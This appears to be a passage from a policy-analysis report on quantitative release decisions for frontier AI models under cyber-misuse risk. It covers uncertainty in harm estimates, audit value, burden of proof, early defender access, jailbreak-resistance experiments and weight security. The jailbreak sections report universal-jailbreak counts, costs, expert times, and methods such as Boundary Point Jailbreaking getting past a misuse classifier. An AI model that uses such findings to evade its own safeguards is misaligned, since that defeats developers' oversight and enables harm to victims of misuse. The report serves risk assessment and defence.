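A developer can ignore uncertainty and compare a single estimate with a threshold. In an example from *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), an organisation considers a system acceptable because its estimated score of 0.18 is below the organisation's risk threshold of 0.25. The example gives no range around 0.18, although the paper recommends confidence bounds for estimated harm rates.

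*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests two ways to judge whether a model's uplift, the extra ability it gives an attacker, is below the threshold. A developer could check whether the mean estimate is below the threshold, or it could require the upper end of the confidence interval to be below it. If the interval overlaps the threshold, the developer should test more to narrow it.

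To see how much the choice matters, suppose the scalar for trusted access follows a lognormal distribution with its median at the estimate of 0.0047. In a lognormal distribution the logarithm of the quantity follows the ordinary bell curve, so the true value is as likely to be more than five times the median as less than a fifth of it. This is a reasonable shape for the exposure scalar, which is mostly a product of several uncertain terms. If the 90% interval runs from the median divided by F to the median multiplied by F, then

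σ = ln F / 1.645

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

95th percentile = median × F

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. The table applies these formulas to the central estimate of USD 0.32 billion.

| 90% interval, each way (F) | Median harm (USD bn) | Mean harm (USD bn) | 95th percentile (USD bn) | Chance of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.3% |
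| 3 times | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 4% |
| 5 times | 0.32 | 0.51 | 1.6 | 12% |
| 10 times | 0.32 | 0.84 | 3.2 | 21% |
| 20 times | 0.32 | 1.7 | 6.3 | 26% |

Trusted access always passes a rule based on the median. It fails a rule based on the mean once the interval extends more than a factor of about 12 in each direction, because e^(σ²/2) then exceeds the break-even factor. It fails a rule based on the 95th percentile once the interval extends more than a factor of about 3.2 in each direction, which is the break-even factor itself.

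The mean rises above the median because the distribution is skewed. With an interval of ten times each way, if the safeguards turn out ten times better than estimated, yearly harm falls by USD 0.28 billion and can't fall much further because it can't go below zero. If they turn out ten times worse, harm rises by USD 2.85 billion. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the larger increase raises the mean. With this interval, the release exceeds the limit in 21% of cases, and those cases account for about 70% of the expected harm.

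The mean is the natural choice because the limit is stated as an expected harm, but it depends heavily on unlikely bad cases, which testers know least about. A percentile is easier to audit, but it doesn't reflect how severe the harm could be beyond that percentile. The median is a poor choice because a developer that had tested nothing could get the same verdict as one that had tested for a year.

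Suppose each of the four barriers is uncertain by the same factor. If the errors are independent, trusted access passes the 95th-percentile rule only when auditors know each barrier to within a factor of about 1.8 in either direction. That limit falls to about 1.3 if the errors all go in the same direction, perhaps because auditors underestimated the same group of skilled attackers every time. Under the rule on the mean, the limits are about 3.5 for independent errors and 1.9 for errors in the same direction.

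These limits don't depend much on the details. A lognormal distribution has no upper bound, but exposure can't exceed the value for open weights. Capping the distribution at that value lowers the mean by under 1% at the point where the rule on the mean fails. Uncertainty about the cybercrime baseline also has a limited effect, because its interval extends further down than up. If a lognormal distribution is also fitted to that interval, the tolerable width for the scalar is about 3.1 times under the 95th-percentile rule and 15 times under the rule on the mean.

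Anterola and colleagues left this kind of calculation for later, so nobody has measured how uncertain the exposure scalar is. An earlier study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, carried its experts' uncertainty through a simulation. In almost every scenario, the spread of estimated risk grew as the assumed AI capability rose, and no single input explained most of the spread. If the same is true of safeguards, a more capable model could fail the stricter rules even if the best guess for the scalar stayed the same, and better data on one barrier would help only a little.

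### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Putting a distribution on the scalar still assumes that the rest of the calculation is correct. The largest known doubt about the calculation's structure is whether AI also makes attacks by already active criminals more successful. If it does, trusted access adds the USD 0.82 billion a year calculated earlier, and the break-even factor drops to 1.2. The release then fails the 95th-percentile rule if the scalar is uncertain by more than a factor of 1.2 in either direction, and fails the rule on the mean if it is uncertain by more than a factor of about 2.8. Someone who thinks the calculations with and without this effect are equally likely to be right could average them, which puts the limit for the mean at a factor of about 5.7.

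Better tests of the safeguards would not settle this question, which is about how much AI helps an experienced fraudster. Incident data might.

The verdict is also sensitive to the number of extra attempts. Harm is proportional to that number, so the same factor of 3.2 applies: the verdict would change if there were 3.2 times as many extra attempts as assumed, for example if phishing grew by 63% instead of 20%. Anterola and colleagues warn that software running attacks at machine speed could let one person launch orders of magnitude more attempts than the number of human attackers would suggest. Excluding 99% of attackers might then prevent far less than 99% of the harm, because one attacker who got through could do the work of many. In that case, rate limits and monitoring would matter more than the identity check.

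The pathways may also depend on one another. Stolen logins can lead to ransomware attacks, but the example adds the two together. Anterola and colleagues suggest replacing the sum with an attack tree, a diagram of how one step leads to the next, which would count each final outcome with its own probability.

### What an audit is worth

Because so much depends on the safeguard parameter, more testing may be worthwhile. Decision analysts judge this using the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. *Rationalising data collection for supporting decision making in building energy systems* (2024) gives the standard definitions for perfect and imperfect measurements. The cost of the measurement is then subtracted from that value. If every possible result would lead to the same decision, the value is zero, however accurate the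 measurement.

Suppose a developer is choosing between trusted access and internal use, and trusted access is worth USD 1 billion a year to legitimate users. The harm reference is then also the point at which costs exceed benefits. The safeguards have an 80% chance of being as good as estimated, with harm of USD 0.32 billion, and a 20% chance of being ten times worse, with harm of USD 3.16 billion. An audit fails 80% of weak systems and 10% of sound ones. These probabilities are invented for the example.

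| What the developer knows | Chance of this result | Chance that safeguards are weak | Expected harm (USD bn) | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | n/a | 20% | 0.89 | Release |
| The system passes the audit | 76% | 5% | 0.47 | Release |
| The system fails the audit | 24% | 67% | 2.21 | Withhold |

Without an audit, the developer releases the model and society gains USD 0.11 billion on average. An audit raises the average gain to USD 0.41 billion because the developer withholds the model if the audit fails. The audit is worth about USD 0.29 billion, compared with USD 0.43 billion for a perfect audit. A poor audit that failed 30% of weak systems and 25% of sound ones would add no value to this decision, because expected harm would stay just below USD 1 billion even after a failed audit.

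An audit of the safety-filtered API would also be worth nothing under the same rule. The API's estimated harm is USD 39 billion a year, so even if an auditor found the filters ten times better than estimated, the harm would still be almost four times the limit. A study that looked only at how state-level attackers evade identity checks would likewise be worth nothing. Auditors of trusted access would do best to start with AT3 and with any weakness that affects all tiers.

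The developer may see the audit differently if it earns money from the release and does not pay for the damage from the cybercrime, because it would face a 24% chance of losing a product. Potential victims would gain the most from the audit but have no say in whether it happens.

Some organisations already apply this test to experiments. For business projects, *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) recommends against a pilot that would cost more than its information is expected to be worth, unless there is another stated reason to run it. That exception matters for safeguards too, because an evaluation that cannot change today's release decision may still reveal a flaw the developer can fix. *From More to Better* (2026) similarly argues that each evaluation should have a clear role in decisions, but that not every one has to decide a launch.

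The result also has to arrive while someone can still act on it. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) examined a deployed system. Evaluators produced findings every two weeks for five months, but the firm changed the live product only three times. The firm may have lacked the capacity for repairs, or it may have bundled them into a few updates. Either way, many findings took a long time to have any effect. Audits of release decisions face a similar problem if a developer can release a model before receiving the reviewers' comments, as Anthropic's current policy allows.

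*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed template for reporting evaluations, asks evaluators to state which results would lead to which actions, such as releasing the model or adding safeguards. If a developer wrote this down before an audit, outsiders could tell whether any result would have stopped the release.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is consistent with either verdict, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) expresses this as a loss ratio, the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. A developer that wants to minimise expected loss should release only if the odds that the model is unsafe are no higher than one divided by that ratio. At a ratio of 100, the chance that the model is unsafe has to be below about 1%.

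The rules on the median and the 95th percentile each imply a loss ratio. The median rule allows a release when the chance of exceeding the limit is at most one half, which treats an unsafe release and a needless delay as equally bad. The 95th-percentile rule allows a chance of up to 5%, which corresponds to a loss ratio of 19. At Kaur's ratio of 100, auditors would have to know the scalar for trusted access to within a factor of about 2.3 in either direction. But the ratio treats every unsafe release as equally bad, while the rule on the mean counts a release that is ten times over the limit as much worse than one that is slightly over.

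If the burden of proof instead fell on whoever wants to restrict a model, the developer could release it unless there was a 95% chance that harm exceeded the limit. Trusted access would pass easily. The safety-filtered API would still fail unless its scalar were uncertain by more than a factor of 39 in either direction. On these estimates, who bears the burden determines whether trusted access is allowed but makes little difference to public release.

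Supporters of putting the burden of proof on developers point out that developers hold most of the evidence. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies to AI developers an argument from Judge Weeramantry, who dissented when the International Court of Justice considered New Zealand's request over French nuclear testing in 1995. He reasoned that a party threatening irreversible damage may also hold most of the information about it, and so should have to show that the activity is safe. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* also describes a weaker reading of the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty permits governments to restrict an activity but does not oblige them to.

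Developers have accepted part of this burden voluntarily. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI activated its stronger safeguards for GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent in 2025 without definitive evidence that the models had reached its High level. Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had passed a threshold. Both developers added protection because they were unsure what their models could do, but these examples don't settle what a developer should do when it is unsure how well the safeguards work.

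*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* recommends a margin of safety and argues that some thresholds should ignore model guardrails, because people could easily bypass or remove virtually all of them when it was written. In the exposure scalar, refusals and filters would then get no credit, but identity checks would still count. The argument depends on evidence about guardrails from early 2025, which later tests could overturn.

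Withholding a useful model also deprives people of its benefits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) judged in April 2025 that the benefits of frontier models with open weights probably outweighed their marginal risks, but that this could change with later models. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds relative to a baseline, so the choice of baseline can shift the burden of proof without anyone announcing it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers use different baselines. A developer that compares its model with rivals' unprotected models has less to prove than one that compares it with a world without AI. If each release becomes the baseline for the next, total risk can grow even though each increase looks small.

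The burden should probably also depend on whether a mistake can be undone. A developer that finds too much misuse under trusted access can close accounts or withdraw the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) emphasises that open weights give people permanent access, and it proposes delaying such a release until the model meets concrete, testable criteria. A single loss ratio for all release conditions would miss this difference. It would make sense to demand much stronger evidence for open weights than for a small trial with known customers, which the developer can expand as evidence comes in.

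*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) favours giving established defenders easier access to frontier models than attackers, but notes that it is hard to define who counts as an established defender. Delaying public release would then do less harm, because the people who can fix software flaws would not have to wait for proof that public access is safe.

### A model of who gets access first

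Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, quantify that arrangement by modelling a release as a game in which an AI developer moves first, and then a defender and an attacker compete over software flaws. The developer can release a model to both sides at once, keep it from both, or give it to the defender some weeks before the attacker.

The competition lasts 48 weekly rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Users install the patch gradually, and full coverage takes another nine weeks, a figure taken from industry data on repair times. The attacker has to either find the flaw and write an exploit, or work out an exploit from a shipped patch. Each side can attempt one step a week, and its chance of success depends on its AI model. An attacker with a working exploit does one unit of damage a week, less the share of users who have installed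 the patch.

Landolt and colleagues solve the game backwards from the last week, so that both sides play as well as possible at every point. The developer's payoff is the defender's welfare minus a penalty for each week the attacker has to wait. They could not find public data on the size of this penalty and set it at 0.05 units a week in the main case.

The language model GPT-5.1, playing five security experts, estimated the success probabilities from benchmark results and developers' reports. For example, it estimated that an attacker's weekly chance of writing an exploit rises from 0.14 with Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.26 with Mythos Preview, while the defender's chance of writing a patch rises only from 0.24 to 0.31.

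The averages below, calculated from the panel's estimates for a single flaw, show why the order of access matters.

| Models in use | Average time for the defender to ship a patch | Average time for the attacker to find the flaw and write an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

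The better model speeds up both sides, but the defender has more steps to complete and cannot make users install patches any faster. If both sides get the model together, the attacker's lead grows from about a week and a half to three weeks. If the defender gets it early, the defender finishes first. The pattern is the same in the full game. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's welfare barely changed, from −13.79 to −13.22. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had only Opus 4.6, the defender's welfare improved to −9.47. The verdict therefore depends on the gap between the two sides' models and hardly at all on how capable the models are.

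When there were two flaws, the best choice for the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was to give defenders the model 24 weeks early. This improved their welfare by 3.48 units compared with immediate public release, with a loss of 1.2 units from the delay. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview. One of them, Mozilla, reportedly used it to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, roughly ten times as many as with Opus 4.6.

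Landolt and colleagues tested how much the result depended on the panel's estimates. They drew 150 sets of success probabilities for each of four successive model upgrades and solved the one-flaw version of the game again for each set. Early access for defenders was the best choice in 80% to 95% of draws, depending on the upgrade, with the highest share for Mythos Preview. The preferred length of early access was less certain. For Mythos Preview, the median was 12 weeks, and the middle 80% of draws ranged from 9 to 15 weeks.

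The draws probably understate the uncertainty. They reflect disagreement among five roles played by one language model. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, human experts expected much larger increases in risk than simulated experts did. Landolt and colleagues also drew each probability independently, although a panel that overrates a model's skill at one step may well overrate it at others.

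More importantly for safeguards, the draws never vary the attacker's access. The attacker has no access to the new model until the waiting period ends, which amounts to an exposure scalar of zero. Real attackers might get past the identity checks, steal the weights or obtain a similar model from another developer, which can't happen in the game because it has only one developer. If attackers get the model on the first day, early access brings no benefit and the developer still loses 1.2 units from the delay. A simple adjustment to the figures for the 24-week period suggests that early access would remain better than public release unless the chance of this happening were above about 65%.

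Giving defenders access first can therefore still be better than giving the model to everyone, even if the safeguards are quite leaky. However, the game sets no limit on acceptable harm, so early access can be the best available choice and still cause harm above the USD 1 billion reference. To judge whether the harm would exceed that reference, a developer would need to know the exposure scalar far more precisely.

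## Experiments on jailbreak resistance

The exposure scalar includes a term for capability retention (C), the share of a model's dangerous usefulness that remains despite its refusals and filters. Researchers measure it by attacking the safeguards. Some run a fixed set of attacks and count how many succeed, while others record how many hours or dollars it takes to find a universal jailbreak. A few also measure how well the model performs once jailbroken. These measures can give conflicting results, because a specialist may need only a few hours to jailbreak a model that withstood every attack in a fixed set.

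### A fixed set of attacks on four models

Timm, Struppek and colleagues, who work with the research non-profit FAR.AI, ran the same attacks on the flagship models of four developers in July 2026 (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They broke jailbreaks, mostly public ones, into 67 components and combined these into 1,500 attacks. An experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses) assembled 500 of them, and the team drew the other 1,000 at random.

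Timm and colleagues tested whether attacks could get help with 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five areas. Half of the goals were technical requests that are dangerous whatever the reason for asking, and the other half stated the harmful aim more openly. Running every attack on every goal would have cost too much, so they first tried each attack on eight goals per area. They tried attacks that worked on at least half of those on 24 new goals, and then tried the ones that passed that round on all 72. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the goals in one area.

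| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average spending per jailbreak found (random search) | Estimated cost of finding and confirming one, by area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | USD 58 | USD 102 to 206; biology above 14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | USD 278 | USD 307 to 581; biology above 14,200 |
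| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found | above USD 14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found | above USD 14,200 |

The average cost is the team's spending divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. The last column is an estimate of what an attacker with the same tools would spend to find one jailbreak and confirm that it works reliably. By either measure, the weakest and strongest models differ by more than a hundredfold. An attacker refused by one model can therefore try another developer's, which limits how much one developer's safeguards can reduce total harm.

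In the technical report for its AI Security Leaderboard, FAR.AI found that USD 58 was enough, on average, to develop a jailbreak of Grok 4.5 that passed the 75% mark in at least one area. No attack passed that mark for biology. The report therefore doesn't support FAR.AI's broader claim in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that USD 58 was enough to develop an attack that got harmful information from the model in every area. The expert attacks on the previous version, Grok 4.3, included ten universal jailbreaks for biology.

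The team's grading method may make the biology result look better than it is. An answer counted as a success only if three automated graders all rated it compliant, relevant and sufficiently detailed. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the graders had wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If those errors were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of goals to score 75%. In biology the graders missed a third of real successes, so an attack that worked every time would score about 67% and fail. The errors can't be perfectly even, since ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did pass. Still, the counts are probably too low, and the absence of universal jailbreaks for biology is weaker evidence than the same result for cyberattacks, where the graders missed only 11% of real successes.

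Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers were accurate or would help someone carry out an attack. They argue that neither this omission nor the grading errors would change the ranking, which is plausible given the size of the gap.

### What the static test leaves out

Alongside the results, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under it, developers should deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily found version of the listed attacks reliably lets someone get usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The standard requires only defences that other developers already use and have described publicly. A model that fails it therefore has weaknesses its developer could have fixed with known methods, though meeting the standard does not rule out other weaknesses.

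The test used only static attacks, which the team fixed in advance. It left out dynamic attacks, which adapt to the model's responses, because they would have cost too much to run at this scale. Timm and colleagues note that dynamic attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, which are the ones with clean results. The test also covered only text conversations, not tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps.

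Five days after the leaderboard's launch, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reported that a universal jailbreak had made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks. Gleave is the head of FAR.AI. The article also mentions an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak that led the US government to suspend access to Claude Fable 5. Neither case contradicts the leaderboard, but the static test found no universal jailbreak for either model.

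### How long experts need

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has skilled people search for a universal jailbreak and records how long they take. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. Finding jailbreaks for biological misuse took experts about 40 times as long on the later one. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by AISI researcher Davies, gives what seem to be the underlying times, 10 minutes for the earlier model and 7 hours for the later one.

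Some safeguards improved less. According to the talk's summary, getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. Developers have put the most work into a few kinds of request, so strong resistance to biological misuse is little evidence of resistance to fraud or phishing, which account for much of the harm in the cyber estimate. Davies also found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance. He attributes the gains to engineering effort, so a developer can't expect a more capable model to be harder to jailbreak without further work.

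By the end of 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. In 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI researchers developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version held up.

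Timm's team tested GPT-5.5 a few months later and found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI's updates may explain the difference, or the static attacks may have been too weak to find what specialists could. If an expert charges USD 200 an hour, six hours of work costs USD 1,200, less than a tenth of the minimum cost that the leaderboard gives for its two strongest models. That minimum is the price of a random search with one set of tools, and a skilled attacker has cheaper methods.

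There is also some second-hand evidence for the next model, GPT-5.6. According to a summary of OpenAI's safety report by Penligent, a security vendor, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and blocked them, and AISI expected further work to uncover similar ones. As of late October 2026, AISI does not appear to have published its own post on the misuse safeguards of a later hosted model.

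The time needed to find a jailbreak is a better guide than a success rate to the difficulty a determined attacker would face, but it depends on who is attacking. AISI's researchers have practice that most criminals lack, so a typical criminal would need longer. But only one person has to find the jailbreak if others can copy it.

### How much help remains after a jailbreak

A jailbreak that gets past the safeguards could still make the model less capable, because the model has to process a strange and often complicated input. Researchers call this loss of capability the jailbreak tax. A developer might count the tax as a safeguard, and it would then lower C even for attackers with a working jailbreak.

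In May 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured how much worse the models then did on five sets of science questions, mostly in biology (*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*). Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked real safeguards. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as an attacker would.

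Jailbreaks reduced the performance of Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, by 33.1% on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost only 7.7% when it could reason at maximum length. The average includes clumsy jailbreaks that an informed attacker would avoid. With Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that AISI published in February 2026, Opus 4.6 lost 2%. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to assume in their safety cases that jailbreaks will meaningfully reduce a model's capability. Anthropic has no obvious interest in this conclusion, because it removes an argument the company could have used for its own models.

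The evidence is weaker for hacking than for biology. All five question sets were multiple-choice, and jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that needed more reasoning, by an average of 21.8% on the set that needed the most and 12.0% on the set that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a multi-step task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals by 40%. By contrast, the jailbreaks appeared to preserve GPT-5.6's performance on public hacking tests, according to Penligent's summary.

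Even a 40% loss would not help public access much, because it would cut exposure by a factor of about 1.7, whereas Anterola and colleagues estimate that staying within the maximum allowable exposure requires a factor of 68. A developer should therefore treat C as near 1 for an attacker with a good jailbreak. The average over all attackers could be lower, because many would never obtain a jailbreak, but a developer can't count on this once a jailbreak is circulating.

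On the same estimates, trusted access can still pass if C is 1, but only if rate limits and monitoring stop at least about 70% of the harm that gets past the identity check. Refusals and filters could still help by slowing attackers down or alerting staff to a suspicious account. Testers would have to measure these effects separately and include them in the terms for throughput and detection failure.

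### What the filters stop

Zhu and colleagues also tested the jailbreaks against the biology misuse classifier that Anthropic was using. They sent 25 harmful requests through each jailbreak to three protected Claude models. Boundary Point Jailbreaking got 92 to 100% of the requests past the classifier and reduced capability by less than 5%. The next best jailbreak got 84% through on two of the three models and reduced capability by 10 to 14%. Some elaborate jailbreaks got half or more through but reduced capability by about a third, and most of the rest got almost nothing through.

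The best jailbreak defeats the classifier almost completely, though an average over all the jailbreaks would make the classifier look fairly strong. An attacker who can choose will use the best jailbreak available, so the exposure scalar should not use the average success rate on a fixed list. The sample of 25 requests is small, but it is large enough to show that the classifier does not reliably stop the best jailbreak.

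Both this test and the leaderboard used only harmful requests, so a service that refused everything would get a perfect score. The results therefore do not show how often the protection blocks ordinary users' harmless requests. Even a filter that rarely makes mistakes can block many of them. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful and the filter wrongly blocks one harmless request in 1,000. It then blocks about 100 harmless requests for every harmful one, even if it catches all of the harmful ones. The developer can loosen the filter to reduce this, but more attacks will get through. Jailbreak results are hard to compare unless each is reported with the share of harmless requests refused at the same filter setting.

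### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers draw attacks at random from some pool, and a fraction p of the attacks in the pool would succeed. The chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this chance is still at least 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Independent attacks, all failed | Upper limit on the success rate |
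|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The result for 200 attacks happens to match the maximum allowable exposure of about 1.5% in the cyber example, but the first figure is a share of attack attempts and the second is a share of yearly harm. Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 1.5% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 46 attempts.

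Timm and colleagues use the same rule to get their minimum average cost of USD 14,200. If all 1,000 random attacks fail, at most 0.3% of such attacks would work, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average. Some attackers would pay less, because at a success rate of 0.3%, about a quarter would find a working jailbreak within their first 100 attempts.

The limit also applies only to the pool of attacks from which the testers drew. On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the attacks that the red-teamer chose, although both sets used the same components. Someone who tested only random attacks would have underestimated the rate for an expert's attacks by a factor of 12. A clean result sets no limit for dynamic attacks, which were in neither pool.

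The other weakness is that the attacks may not be independent, because the team built all 1,500 around 23 basic strategies. If attacks that share a strategy always succeeded or failed together, 1,500 failures would amount to 23 independent tests, and the upper limit would be 12% instead of 0.2%. The right limit is probably in between, because an attack's other components also matter. For models with successful jailbreaks, Timm's team corrected the cost estimates for near-duplicates, but that correction relies on comparing successful attacks, so it can't be used when every attack failed.

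Attackers' results are also linked, because they can share a universal jailbreak. If 1,000 attackers each have an independent 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, ten will succeed on average, and the number will usually be between 4 and 16. If there is instead a 1% chance that someone publishes a jailbreak that works for all of them, the average is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that nobody succeeds and a 1% chance that everyone does. A release rule based on average harm treats the two situations alike. A rule based on the 95th percentile would put the harm in the second situation at zero, even though that is the one in which the safeguards can fail completely.

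### From red-team hours to yearly risk

To turn such results into a release decision, a developer needs to know how much the extra effort reduces harm. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), some of them from AISI, describe one way to do this in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They imagine a developer whose model would be dangerous without safeguards. The developer has to show that the safeguarded model adds less than a fixed amount of expected harm a year through one specific route.

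The developer first pays a red team to get answers to a set of harmful requests that represents the route, and records how much time each member needs. Members earn money for succeeding and hold no shares in the company, so they have no reason to hold back. In this main test, the developer tells members when it would have banned them instead of banning them, and adds the time needed to get a new account. A separate team measures that time by trying to get around the identity checks.

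The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an industry report, explains that developers test components separately to find which one is weak, and together because a combined test can reveal failures that no component shows on its own. The example safety case adds up times that were measured separately, so it could miss failures that appear only in combination.

The next step relates time to the chance of success. For each situation, yearly risk is

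R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D the damage from a success, f(t) the distribution of the time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. The developer calculates R without the AI model and again with the protected model, and the difference is the added risk. (The printed formula for the case without AI uses the success curve for an unprotected model, which seems to be a misprint.)

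The safeguards enter through the success curve. If an attacker makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days with an unprotected model. With safeguards they take r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent getting past the safeguards. The attacker ends up with the same chance of success, only later:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The figures below are invented to show how this works. They are based on 20 attempts a year, USD 1 billion in damage per success, and safeguards that double the time every attacker needs.

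| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Chance of success without AI | With an unprotected model | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 90 days | 30% | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| 180 days | 20% | 3% | 15% | 6% |
| Average | | 0.9% | 5.3% | 1.95% |
| Added harm a year | | | USD 0.88 billion | USD 0.21 billion |

An attacker willing to work for 180 days must use half of that time getting past the safeguards. The attacker then has a 6% chance of success, the same as after 90 days with an unprotected model. The safeguards remove about three quarters of the added harm.

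The result is very different if the delay happens only once. If an attacker spends seven hours finding a universal jailbreak and can then use the model freely, the safeguards take up about one working day out of at least 30, and the added harm goes back up to about USD 0.87 billion. Under these assumptions, the improvement AISI measured, from ten minutes to seven hours, would hardly matter for a project that takes months.

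Safeguards can still work in this model if attackers have to keep finding new jailbreaks. They might have to, because the imagined developer bans accounts and retrains its filters on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours. This can be measured, but AISI's published times are for finding a jailbreak and do not show how long it keeps working. A novice might also need far more than the expert figure of seven hours, in which case that figure overstates the risk until someone shares the jailbreak.

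### The assumptions behind the safety case

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions in their risk model and say that some are false, although developers can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed. The cyber example by Anterola and colleagues instead counts only extra attempts. Each analysis omits the effect that the other measures, so a developer that relied on only one could underestimate the harm.

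The calculation also assumes that time is the only thing the AI model changes. An attacker who fears that the developer will report them to the police might give up sooner, which would make the real risk lower than the estimate. But the model could also increase the damage from a successful attack, which the calculation holds constant.

The argument also assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, and that they gain nothing from making more than a fixed number of requests a day. The second assumption is reasonable for someone who has to spend most of the day in a laboratory, but much less reasonable for cyberattacks, where software can send requests around the clock. Clymer and colleagues accept that the argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm.

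The risk model treats attempts as independent, which they would not be if attackers shared a jailbreak. In the safety case, the developer therefore commits to keep the red team working after release and, if the estimated risk is heading above the limit, to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer's team simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. The yearly risk took three months to reach the limit, because attackers need a long time to complete their attempts.

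The researchers say that the one-month figure is arbitrary. The three-month figure depends on example inputs, and the simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers. An attacker could also collect and save months' worth of answers in a few days, and restricting access weeks later would not take them back. The margin could then be much smaller than two months, and for phishing or fraud there might be none.

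The developer also has to find out about the jailbreak before it can respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete way for outsiders to report jailbreaks, and that the two companies' bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks require participants to sign broad confidentiality agreements. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI, now SpaceXAI, a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

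## Model-weight security and published weights

Refusals, filters, identity checks and account bans only affect people who use the developer's service. A thief who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere without the filters and train the refusals away. The thief needs little else, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by the US research organisation RAND (2024). Running a model of that time took less than half a US cent's worth of computing power per thousand tokens (about 750 words), while training GPT-4 reportedly cost USD 78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly USD 200 million. The thief must also know the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

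### Five levels of security

RAND defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

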